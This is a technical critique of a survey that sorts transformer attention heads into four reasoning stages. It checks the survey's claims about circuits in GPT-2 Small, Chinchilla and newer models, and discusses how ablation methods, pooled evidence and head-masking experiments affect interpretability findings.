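The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, after the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, so the survey's steps put them in the wrong order. Information in a single pass only moves to later layers, so the name movers can't deliver both names for the S-inhibition heads to choose between. In Wang and colleagues' original account, which their experiments support, the model rules out "John" before the name movers copy anything, which is why they attend mainly to "Mary". In the survey's account, the model copies both names and then suppresses one. Elsewhere, Zheng and colleagues say that the model returns to KR or ICI in deeper layers on this task. That would fit name movers with an ICI label, but their numbered steps still put name movers before inhibition.

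The third step has smaller differences. The induction heads attend to the word after "John", not to "John". The S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so any effect they have on John's logit through this route is indirect. Zheng and colleagues also put the induction heads and the duplicate token heads in different stages, one in LR and the other in ICI, although Wang and colleagues describe them as performing the same role.

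The amplification head comes from the Chinchilla study, and Wang and colleagues describe no such head in GPT-2 Small. After the name movers start to raise the answer's logit, other heads also act on it, including the negative name movers, which lower it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid overconfident mistakes, and later work on one such head calls its behaviour copy suppression. Heads can serve more than one task, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found for this circuit, but *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against presuming reuse in a new setting. For the survey's account to hold here, a head would have to carry over to both a different task and a much smaller model.

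The original circuit fits three of the stages better than the survey's account suggests. The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads find the repeated name (ICI), the S-inhibition heads help to rule it out (LR), and the name movers write the answer (EP). This sequence matches the order of the layers and the rule that Wang and colleagues propose. No heads fall under KR because their study did not look for them. LR fits least well, because an S-inhibition head reads a pointer at one position and copies it to another, which is no more like reasoning than what the duplicate token heads do. "Ruling out John" is a step in the rule that several types of head carry out together.

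### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used similar methods on Chinchilla, which has 5,120 heads in 80 layers. Their questions came from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four options labelled A to D and ends with "Answer: (", so the model has to produce a letter.

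Producing the letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about chance, when the researchers checked its choice of letter, and 32% when they checked which answer text it favoured. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. On invented questions that asked only which option matched a given text, only the largest model beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied how the model gets from the right answer to its letter and left the retrieval of knowledge to future work, which makes their study an odd source for two types of KR head.

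They calculated how much each component directly raised the correct letter's logit compared with the average logit of the four letters. Averaged over 128 questions from six topics that the model does well on, 32 heads and 13 FFNs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching in the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that other question. They then sorted the heads by what they attend to, warning that the boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Finally, they used path patching to find the heads that feed into the most interesting group, the correct-letter heads.

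| Layers | Head type | Role in the original study | Main evidence for the role | Survey's stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 24, 26 | Content gatherer | Attend to the end of the right answer's text and bring information to END | Path patching and attention patterns | ICI |
| 40 (strongest head) | Correct letter | Attend to the right letter and raise its logit | Direct effects, patching and altered prompts | LR |
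| Middle (according to the survey) | Uniform, which the survey calls "constant" | Attend about equally to all four letters | Direct effects and attention patterns | KR |
| Middle (according to the survey) | Single letter | Attend mostly to one fixed letter | Direct effects and attention patterns | KR |
| Late | Amplification | Gather information from the last few tokens and perhaps strengthen it | Direct effects, attention patterns and position in the network | EP |

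If C is the right answer, content gatherers bring information from the end of option C's text to the END position. A correct-letter head at END forms a query that means roughly "the third item in the list". The key at the label C matches this query, so the head attends to C and raises its logit. FFNs partly determine what the head reads at the label, because they strengthen the letter's identity at that position.

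To test this account, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many prompts and the part specific to one prompt. Only the product of the two prompt-specific parts indicated which label was right. They also compressed these parts to three dimensions without losing performance. In the strongest head, the keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for a given answer pointed roughly towards the matching corner.

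Replacing the line breaks in the prompts with semicolons made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by prediction error. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly even without any intervention. So "the nth item in a list" is only part of what the heads match, and another part seems specific to A, B, C and D.

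Zheng and colleagues describe the query as "Are you the correct label?" and the key as a letter together with its answer text. Both descriptions conflict with the study. A query this general would be the same for every prompt, so it would appear in the average part, which did not help identify the right label. The key at a label can't contain its own option's text, because the label comes before that text and the model can use only earlier positions. At "B", for example, the model has read option A's text but not option B's. The content gatherers matter because they work at END, after the model has read all the options.

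### Whether the study describes four stages

Lieberum and colleagues propose a three-part order. In their diagram, content gatherers feed the correct-letter heads, which raise the right letter's logit, and the amplification heads then strengthen the result. They say they have not validated every part of the diagram. In the survey's terms, the order is ICI, then LR, then EP, which is a fair summary of the diagram and easier to remember than a list of head names.

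The two KR heads have no established place in this order. Zheng and colleagues write that a model may "initially" use constant or single-letter heads to cover the possible answers. But the researchers who found these heads searched for components that directly raise the answer's logit, which are mostly near the end of the circuit. They did not show that the heads run before the content gatherers or retrieve any knowledge, and they concluded that the groups of components seem to work independently of one another.

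Both types are also more complicated than their labels suggest. A head that added the same amount to all four letters would score zero on the researchers' measure, so the uniform heads must add slightly more to the right letter. Most single-letter heads seem to behave the same way whichever answer is right, so Lieberum and colleagues say that these heads can't solve the task alone, though several together might. Attending to a fixed letter regardless of the question doesn't recall anything relevant to it, even if one could call it a guess and the survey's definition of KR allows for initial guesses.

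If Chinchilla recalls facts to answer these questions, much of the recall should happen before the content gatherers pick out the right answer's text. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that these heads match a compressed form of the question against each option. A KR stage would have to describe what happens before the heads select an answer, but the study barely covers it.

Of the three types of head in the diagram, the amplification heads have the weakest evidence. Lieberum and colleagues inferred their role from their late position in the network and their attention to the last few tokens, and they call it a hypothesis. Three other heads, in layers 26, 32 and 35, have a similar attention pattern but feed the correct-letter heads, perhaps by strengthening the signal from the content gatherers. If so, the model amplifies information both before and after it chooses a letter, and amplifying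 a signal doesn't show that a head belongs to a final stage. The survey also borrows this type of head for the last step of the name task.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of a separate late step. It covers Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Zheng and colleagues cite it for another EP type, the "correct head". Patching at the END position showed that attention in one to three layers determines which letter the model chooses. In a 32-layer Olmo model, layer 24 mattered most for this choice, but the letter's logit rose most in layers 26 and 29. A few heads accounted for the later rise in the letter's probability.

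The clearest evidence for expression preparation (EP) comes from prompts that label the answer options with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. The Olmo and Qwen models sometimes raised the logits of A to D first and switched to the prompt's labels only in later layers. If the models had already chosen an option by then, the later layers only had to express it with the right letter.

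## How evidence from different models and methods was pooled

The survey's account of the name task combines heads from GPT-2 Small, Pythia and Chinchilla in one sequence, and its catalogue of head types combines findings from different models on a larger scale. Zheng and colleagues mark each type with the model families in which researchers found it, such as GPT or Llama, and use a separate mark for toy models. The marks don't show model size, so a head from GPT-2 Small gets the same mark as one from GPT-2 XL. The survey covers experimental methods in a different part, so readers have to work out which methods go with which heads.

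### How the survey divides the methods

Zheng and colleagues divide the methods by whether they require building a new model. Modeling-free methods change something inside the language model while it runs and measure how the output changes. Modeling-required methods add a second model. "Model" is meant loosely here and includes trained classifiers, small transformers and even formulas for scoring heads. The first two columns below follow this division.

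| Group | Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling-free | Adding a direction to a head's output | Later layers respond to that direction | Whether the head normally writes it |
| Modeling-free | Subtracting a direction | The model uses the information at that point | Whether other heads make up for the loss |
| Modeling-free | Zero ablation | The head's output as a whole matters | Which part of the output matters, and whether the zeros themselves disrupt later layers |
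| Modeling-free | Mean ablation | The part of the output that varies between prompts matters | What the head writes on every prompt |
| Modeling-free | Activation patching | A difference between two prompts passes through the head | What the two prompts have in common |
| Modeling-required | Probe | The head's output contains some information | Whether the model uses it |
| Modeling-required | Small model trained on one task | How a complete mechanism works | Whether a large language model has the same mechanism |
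| Modeling-required | Score, such as the Retrieval Score | The head fits a pattern, usually of attention | Whether the pattern affects the answer |

This division is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC, which automatically ablates the connections between components one at a time, falls under modeling-required, although it relies on the same kind of intervention as patching. Probes and small transformers share a category because both need training, but they have different limits. A probe can't change anything in the model under study, and even a complete analysis of a small transformer may not show whether a large model works the same way.

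Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching look more alike than they are. Suppose a head's output on a prompt $x$ is

$$h(x) = c + v(x)$$

where $c$ is the same on every prompt and $v(x)$ varies but averages to zero. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation leaves $c$ in place, and patching from another prompt $x'$ also leaves $c$ but replaces $v(x)$ with $v(x')$. If $c$ raises the logits of all names and $v(x)$ favours "Mary" over "John", only zero ablation removes the head's general push towards names. Zheng and colleagues describe zero and mean ablation together as ways to "eliminate" a head, and cite Wang and colleagues' study of the name task as an example of all three methods.

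### When a different ablation gives a different answer

The circuit from that study kept 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference when Wang and colleagues averaged out the heads outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated this test with small changes to the method. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%.

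The circuit's score depended on how it was measured. Ablating the connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Patching in outputs from single three-name sentences gave lower scores than using averages over many of them, and so did ablating at every token position. The score also depended on whether logit differences were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score in their case as well.

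Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They don't think one method is always correct, because the choice of method partly determines what the circuit is supposed to do. They show this with a tiny model compiled from a program, so that its true algorithm is known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under patching from another input, which leaves it intact. Three automated methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three found it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the methods did.

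The choice of ablation method could also affect whether a stage has any heads. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 Small expect a name should use zero ablation, because Wang and colleagues' mean ablation leaves that mechanism intact. Zheng and colleagues classify that mechanism as knowledge recalling (KR).

Results can also change with the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as a quantity estimated from a sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In some tests they resampled the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. They also varied the wording, the comparison prompts and the settings of the method. The circuits were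 highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Fast approximations of the importance scores added noise, but even the exact scores for GPT-2 Small on the name task varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are more optimistic about some of this variation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. With a better way of scoring connections, their circuits were as stable or more stable when they drew new prompts of the same kind. They also argue that the worst scores on individual prompts, which ran to tens of thousands of percent in Miller and colleagues' tests, arise mostly because the measure divides by the full model's own effect. A circuit that is off by 1 point therefore scores terribly on a prompt where that effect is only 0.01. This is a good explanation of the outliers, but it doesn't explain why the typical score changes with the type of ablation.

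Differences in prompt wording were a harder problem. GPT-2 Small used almost entirely separate sets of connections for two groups of prompt templates that both tested subject-verb agreement. Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

These studies examine whole circuits, mostly as sets of connections, so they don't show that the best-known heads are artefacts. Name movers, for example, also passed Wang and colleagues' separate test of copying. Heads with weaker effects are more likely to drop out of a circuit when the template or ablation changes. The survey's catalogue doesn't record which prompts and method produced each entry, and these details matter especially for the weaker heads.

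### Where twelve of the entries come from

The table traces twelve head types to the main study behind each.

| Head type | Stage | Study | Model and size | Task | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | KR | Jin and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (48 layers), GPT-J (28 layers) | Capitals, after a false statement | Gradients, path patching, zero ablation |
| Negative | KR | Yu and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Yes-or-no questions | Attention score, retraining of heads |
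| Single letter | KR | Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Multiple choice | Direct effect on logits, attention patterns |
| Name mover | ICI | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | Indirect object | Path patching, ablation, test of copying |
| Subject | ICI | Chughtai and colleagues | Mainly Pythia, 2.8 billion | Facts about countries, sports and so on | Effect on logits, split by source token |
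| Induction | LR | Olsson and colleagues | From small attention-only models to much larger ones | Repeated random tokens, ordinary text | Attention and copying, with ablation in the smaller models |
| Function vector | LR | Todd and colleagues | GPT-J (28 layers) to Llama 2, 70 billion | Antonyms, translation, capitals | Patching with average outputs |
| Successor | LR | Gould and colleagues | 31 million to at least 12 billion | Numbers, days, months | Test of what the OV circuit writes |
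| Iteration | LR | Cabannes and colleagues | Two layers, one head each | Parity, copying | Attention patterns, retraining of an FFN |
| Mixed | EP | Chughtai and colleagues | Mainly Pythia, 2.8 billion | Facts about countries, sports and so on | Effect on logits, split by source token |
| Amplification | EP | Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Multiple choice | Direct effect on logits, attention patterns, late position |
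| Correct | EP | Wiegreffe and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5, 1.5 to 8 billion | Multiple choice | Patching |

The survey gives equal weight to results from a transformer with two heads, GPT-2 Small with 144 and Chinchilla with 5,120. The three expression preparation (EP) types in the table come from two tasks, multiple choice and factual recall. Lieberum and colleagues' study supplies two of the table's twelve rows and five types in the full catalogue, spread across all four stages. Its heads share a model and a task, but most comparisons between stages involve different models or tasks. Any apparent difference between KR heads and latent reasoning (LR) heads could therefore come from the stage, the model, the task or the test.

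Pooling evidence is safer for some types of head than for others. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in three families of models, Yin and Steinhardt found induction and function-vector heads in all 12 models they studied, and Jin and colleagues' method of removing heads worked in eight models. The evidence for these types doesn't come from a single network, although each study used its own criteria to identify them.

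Zheng and colleagues also write that Wang and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues independently reached "remarkably similar conclusions" about how mover, induction and inhibition heads work together. Their tasks differed and included syllogistic reasoning, in which a conclusion follows from two premises, but all three teams studied GPT-2. Their agreement is evidence that the heads work together in this way on several tasks in the GPT-2 family, but much weaker evidence that they do so in Llama or Qwen.

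### Entries from outside the survey's scope

Some entries come from models outside the survey's stated scope. For positional heads, Zheng and colleagues cite Raganato and Tiedemann's *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2018), a 2019 study of translation models by Voita and colleagues, and a 2024 study of language models by Ferrando and Voita. For subword merge heads, they cite the 2024 study and a 2019 translation study by Correia and colleagues. The 2024 study is the only source for either type within the stated scope.

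The only source for rare-word heads is the 2019 study by Voita and colleagues. The evidence for syntactic heads seems similarly limited. The journal version of Zheng and colleagues' survey appears to cite that study for them, along with a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues on masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides.

The difference affects what these heads can do, because an encoder receives the whole sentence at once. In "The cat chased mice", an encoder head at "chased" can attend forward to "mice", the verb's object. A head in a decoder-only model can't attend to later words, so it would have to work from "mice" back to "chased". Decoder-only models may well have heads that track grammar, but evidence from encoders can't establish that. Zheng and colleagues call many conclusions from the BERT era outdated, and the translation studies come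 from the same years.

### What a systematic review would have recorded

The survey states its scope but gives no search protocol, rule for including studies or system for weighting them. Systematic reviews, which are common in medicine, require all three. Their reviewers set the question, search strategy and inclusion rules in advance, and record what they excluded and why. They then judge how likely each study is to mislead. If the studies measured the same quantity, they can average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

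Researchers couldn't average the findings about heads because the studies report logit differences, attention scores, changes in accuracy and other quantities with no common unit. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that researchers also don't agree on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. It suggests that statisticians could define a measure for circuits similar to $R^2$, the share of variation that a regression explains.

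Surveys in machine learning are usually narrative, and it would be unfair to hold this one to a stricter standard it never claimed to meet. Its broad collection of scattered names is useful. Still, an inclusion rule would have required Zheng and colleagues to exclude the translation studies or explain why they belonged. A record of the literature search would also have helped, because the catalogue can grow without showing how often researchers look for a head type and fail to find it. A head type enters the catalogue when someone finds and names it, but a researcher who looks for successor heads in a new model and finds none has no new name to contribute.

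Zheng and colleagues acknowledge much of this, but mostly as limitations of the research they review. They list four. Researchers test mechanisms on a few simple tasks, and have found many heads in only a few models or in toy models. Most studies examine heads one at a time. And experiments that support a hypothesis about a circuit don't rule out coincidence, because there is no theory behind them. The second limitation affects the catalogue most directly. They say researchers have not investigated enough whether a head identified in one model has the same function in another, yet the catalogue gives each type of head a single stage, whatever the model.

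They recommend that future work examine how heads behave when prompts change slightly, and design experiments to test whether a mechanism applies universally.

### Four tests of the same heads

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) avoids the pooling problem by applying several tests to the same heads. It covers three instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts cover arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

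| Test | What Quirke did | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set a head's output to zero at every position | The model needs the head for these prompts |
| Decodability | Trained a probe to recognise the task from the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
| Same-prompt repair | After zeroing the head, restored its normal output at some positions | The model needs the head at those positions |
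| Cross-prompt transfer | Inserted the head's output from a prompt asking for a different computation | The output carries the computation into a new prompt |

Quirke chose heads by how selectively the model depended on them. Damage is the fall in the right answer's log-probability, and a head's selectivity is

$$s = \text{damage on the target family} - \text{largest damage on any other family}$$

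Five heads that seemed to matter for clock times in Qwen caused damage of 1.875 when removed together, making the right answer about 6.5 times less likely ($e^{1.875} \approx 6.5$). The largest damage on any other family was 0.486. Head 0.0, the most selective of the five, also passed the repair test. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, compared with 0.06 when its output was restored at the answer. The probe could also identify the task from the selected heads.

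Quirke tested whether the head performs time arithmetic, as this evidence might suggest, by taking its output from prompts asking for a time some hours later and inserting it into prompts asking for an earlier time. If the output carried addition, the later time should have become more likely. Its log-probability rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 when the inserted output came from a prompt asking for the same computation as the target. The log-probabilities of wrong answers and even impossible times also rose. The head seems to carry general information about the source prompt, which is plausible for a head in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little beyond the tokens themselves.

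Other heads failed more clearly. In the table, a repair value slightly above 1 means that restoring the head made the answer slightly more likely than it was before the damage.

| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
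| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (controls moved about as much) |

Two sets of five Mistral heads also passed the repair test and failed to transfer.

The probes identified the family of the prompt with accuracies from 0.76 to 0.93, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers did as well or better, so passing the probe test meant little. Selectivity could also be misleading. One Qwen head looked specific to arithmetic, but when Quirke checked full answers on a larger set of prompts, removing it did about as much harm to other families, mostly clock times.

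A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a success, so Quirke ran positive controls. In the first, adding a known function vector to Qwen raised its success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified, but the rate stayed at 0 when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. For the second, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer three times on addition and subtraction modulo 10. In one run, the model stored the operation compactly in its residual stream, and changing it there switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change. The other two runs did not form such a state clearly enough to test.

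Neither control shows that the method could detect an operation carried by one attention head in a real model given a prompt for a different task. The main experiments test this case, so they might have missed a portable operation. Quirke accepts this and claims only that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee passing the fourth.

The full transfer test, with its controls, covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. Each family had 25 prompts with fixed wording, and many of the transfer results are single estimates without confidence intervals. A further experiment tested two-step sums such as $(a + b) \times c$ only in Qwen. Adding a direction that separated addition from subtraction produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials each way, and a second form, $(a \pm b) + c$, gave the same result. An attempt to repeat this in Llama failed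 for technical reasons and gave no evidence either way.

Still, the Qwen case shows the risk of combining different kinds of evidence in one catalogue, because three of the four tests would have supported a label that the fourth did not. Few of the survey's entries have had all four tests. Function-vector heads come closest to passing the transfer test, since Todd and colleagues moved these heads' outputs into prompts with no examples. Wang and colleagues also did a kind of transfer when they patched S-inhibition heads, which could make GPT-2 Small favour the wrong name. The evidence for amplification heads is much thinner.

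Quirke sorts heads by whether the model needs them while processing the prompt or while producing the answer, which is a little like separating in-context identification from expression preparation. But these labels describe particular heads on particular prompts, and Quirke argues against treating them as general classes until they hold up in more models and tasks.

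## Experiments that look for cognitive functions in heads directly

Zheng and colleagues had to assign stages to heads that other researchers had found while studying other questions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, instead started with eight cognitive functions and searched for the heads behind each one. They used the same questions and tests in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

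The table lists the functions. The last column, which is not part of the study, gives the closest stage in the survey.

| Function | What it covers | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finding information in the text | ICI |
| Knowledge recall | Using stored facts or procedures | KR |
| Semantic understanding | Interpreting words and concepts | ICI |
| Syntactic understanding | Analysing grammar | ICI |
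| Mathematical calculation | Arithmetic and other numerical operations | LR |
| Logical reasoning | Drawing conclusions by rules of logic | LR |
| Inference | Working out what the text implies | LR |
| Decision-making | Choosing among options | LR |

No function on the list corresponds to expression preparation. The list also isn't independent of earlier work on heads, because Ma and colleagues' labelling instructions describe knowledge recall as "corresponding to the memory head".

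### From questions to labelled steps

Ma and colleagues took 750 questions from five benchmarks that test arithmetic, common sense and logical relations between sentences. They asked GPT-4o to split each question into sub-questions that each need only one function. One question asks what an $80 newspaper subscription costs after a 45% discount. GPT-4o split it into two retrieval steps (the normal price and the discount) and two calculation steps (the $36 saved and the final price of $44).

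Three annotators checked whether the steps made sense and corrected the labels. Another model, o4-mini, checked the answers, and a person settled any disagreements. This left 570 questions and 3,402 sub-questions, which make up the CogQA data set.

The labels describe how a person might solve each problem, and a model asked only for the final price might solve it differently. Some labels are also hard to tell apart. The instructions to GPT-4o define both inference and logical reasoning as drawing conclusions from given information by following rules of logic. Ma and colleagues later found that the heads for reasoning, inference and decision-making had similar importance rankings, and compared this to the overlap between related functions in the brain. Overlapping labels could also produce similar rankings.

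### Finding the heads

The search for heads has five steps:

1. The model answers a sub-question, with the earlier sub-questions and their answers in the prompt.
2. o4-mini picks up to five important tokens in the answer. For each head, the researchers average its output over these tokens and attach the average output of all the heads in its layer.
3. They train a small neural network on the outputs of all heads together to predict which of the eight functions the sub-question needs. On held-out sub-questions it was right 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.
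4. They score each head's importance to each function.
5. They rank the heads by this score and keep those that come before the "elbow", where the curve of scores flattens out.

The importance of head $j$ to function $c$ is

$$I_j^{(c)} = \text{average over sub-questions of}\;\; \frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial \bar{x}_j} \cdot \bar{x}_j$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the head's averaged output and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's score for the function. Roughly, this estimates how much the head's output adds to the network's confidence that the sub-question needs function $c$.

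Besides the usual limits of a probe, the network might learn to recognise the form of the answers. A calculation step often ends in a number such as "36", while a recall step may end in a phrase about surfboarders needing to be in the water. A head that only detects number tokens could then look like a calculation head.

The result also depends on which tokens the researchers use to find the heads. In Llama3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues picked the top 50 retrieval heads in several ways and masked each set. When they used the first token of the answer to find the heads, 89% of retrieval answers stayed the same after masking. The figure was about 48% with the five important tokens and 12% when they averaged over all the tokens. They chose the five-token version for their main experiments, even though masking the all-token heads changed more answers in this test.

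Ma and colleagues describe the heads for each function as sparse. In Llama3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the elbow rule selected between 59 heads (for calculation) and 142 (for logical reasoning) per function. Each set is fairly small, but the eight sets have 828 entries in total, equal to 81% of the model's head count. Either most heads have a cognitive function or many appear in several sets. Neither fits well with the idea of a few specialized heads, and the paper doesn't report how much the sets overlap.

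### What masking does, and what "accuracy" measures

Ma and colleagues tested the heads by multiplying the heads' outputs by a small factor such as 0.001, which is nearly the same as zero ablation. They compared this with masking an equal number of random heads.

Their main measure, which they call accuracy, is the share of answers that still resemble what the model wrote without masking. An answer counts as unaffected if it shares enough word sequences with the original (a BLEU score above 0.8) or passes a looser threshold of 0.6 on either ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, or similarity of meaning. The measure doesn't check whether answers are right, so a wrong answer that stays the same counts as accurate. An answer that changes from 36 to 38 might also pass, if the two numbers score as close in meaning.

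The results for seven of the functions in Llama3.1-8B were:

| Function | Heads selected | Answers unaffected, random heads masked | Answers unaffected, function's heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 118 | 84.71% | 8.24% |
| Knowledge recall | 105 | 83.84% | 38.38% |
| Semantic understanding | 60 | 97.50% | 75.00% |
| Calculation | 59 | 83.08% | 66.17% |
| Inference | 139 | 70.18% | 52.63% |
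| Logical reasoning | 142 | 54.69% | 4.69% |
| Decision-making | 124 | 90.91% | 4.55% |

Masking the selected heads did more damage than masking random heads in every row, so the method clearly finds heads that matter. The functions are harder to compare with one another because the researchers masked more than twice as many heads for logical reasoning as for calculation. Some of the test sets are also small. The percentages for decision-making are consistent with a set of 22 sub-questions, which would mean the number of unaffected answers fell from 20 to 1. Ma and colleagues report no error bars and say they believe the experiment doesn't need them.

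Across the six models and eight functions, masking the selected heads did no more damage than masking random heads in four cases. In Llama3.2-3B, for example, 80.10% of calculation answers survived masking of the calculation heads, compared with 69.65% for random heads.

Random masking could also be very damaging, although Ma and colleagues call its effect marginal. In Qwen3-8B, it changed about four-fifths of the answers on logical reasoning. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking 50 random heads in Llama3.1-8B also lowered average accuracy on multilingual math problems from 60.7% to 42.0%. The loss was 6 points in English and 34 in Swahili, so the harm from masking random heads depends heavily on the task.

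Random heads may also be the wrong comparison if they come from different layers. Ma and colleagues found that retrieval heads cluster in the middle layers, so masking them concentrates the damage there, while masking random heads spreads it across the model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spreads the removed parameters across layers to rule out damage to one critical layer. A simple fix for Ma and colleagues' experiment would be to draw the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

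### Double dissociation

Showing that masked heads matter for a function doesn't show that they specialise in it, because they could matter for every function. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study brain damage. Their standard solution is to look for a double dissociation, where damage to one brain area impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to another impairs task 2 but not task 1.

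Finding that damage to A impairs only task 1 is weak evidence by itself, because task 1 may simply be harder and suffer first from any damage. But if damage to B impairs only task 2, task 1 can't just be the more fragile task. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) gives the classic example from language. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but still understand others, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

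Ma and colleagues ran the equivalent test on retrieval and recall by masking each set of heads and measuring both functions. They report accuracy and COMET scores. COMET is a graded measure developed for judging translations, which they use to compare the masked model's answers with the originals.

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval accuracy | Recall accuracy | Retrieval COMET | Recall COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
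| Llama3.1-8B | Random | 84.71 | 83.84 | 90.83 | 87.85 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.24 | 33.33 | 44.96 | 72.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Recall | 75.29 | 38.38 | 86.79 | 56.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29 | 53.54 | 92.81 | 89.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24 | 57.58 | 59.19 | 79.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18 | 30.30 | 83.31 | 64.81 |

In Llama3.1-8B, the accuracy results show only half of a double dissociation. Compared with masking random heads, masking recall heads cut recall by 45 points and retrieval by only 9. But masking retrieval heads cut both, and left recall slightly lower than masking recall heads did. The percentages are consistent with 99 recall questions, so 33 answers were unaffected by masking retrieval heads and 38 by masking recall heads, a difference too small to show which set matters more for recall. Ma and colleagues write that masking a function's own heads causes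 a significantly larger drop than masking others, but their accuracy figures for recall in this model contradict that.

The COMET scores do agree with them. Masking retrieval heads lowered the recall score by about 16 points, and masking recall heads lowered it by about 31. Perhaps masking the retrieval heads pushes many recall answers just below the accuracy threshold, while masking the recall heads changes slightly fewer answers, but by more. Whatever the reason, the conclusion about this model depends on which measure is used.

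The separation is much clearer in Qwen3-8B. Masking retrieval heads halved retrieval accuracy and left recall about 4 points above the random baseline. Masking recall heads lowered recall by 23 points and retrieval by 4. This is close to a textbook double dissociation, although it is a single result without error bars.

The Llama result has a plausible explanation, but that explanation should also apply to Qwen3-8B, which doesn't show the same pattern. Recall depends on reading the prompt, so heads that find information there would matter for recall as well, while recall heads would matter little for copying a price out of the question.

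Shared heads are another possible cause. If Llama's 118 retrieval heads and 105 recall heads were drawn at random from its 1,024 heads, they would have about 12 in common ($118 \times 105 / 1024$), and the real overlap could be larger. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) made the same calculation for heads whose removal pushes a model towards Broca-like or Wernicke-like language. Over 13 pairs, the two sets shared 517 heads, against 165 expected by chance, even though the two disorders are the standard human example of a dissociation.

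Two functions out of eight are also a small sample. A full test would mask each of the eight sets and measure all eight functions, giving 64 results per model. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes three ways a system could organise different abilities, which suggest different results. If the abilities share one general resource, masking any important set should hurt all of them. If they have specialised mechanisms, masking a set should mainly hurt its own function. If they use distributed representations, from which the system selects what each task needs, whole heads may be the wrong unit to mask.

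Even a perfect grid would not settle what each set of heads should be called. Retrieval answers mostly repeat words from the prompt and recall answers mostly don't, so "heads that copy" might describe the retrieval set as well as any cognitive term does.

### Zeros further down the chain

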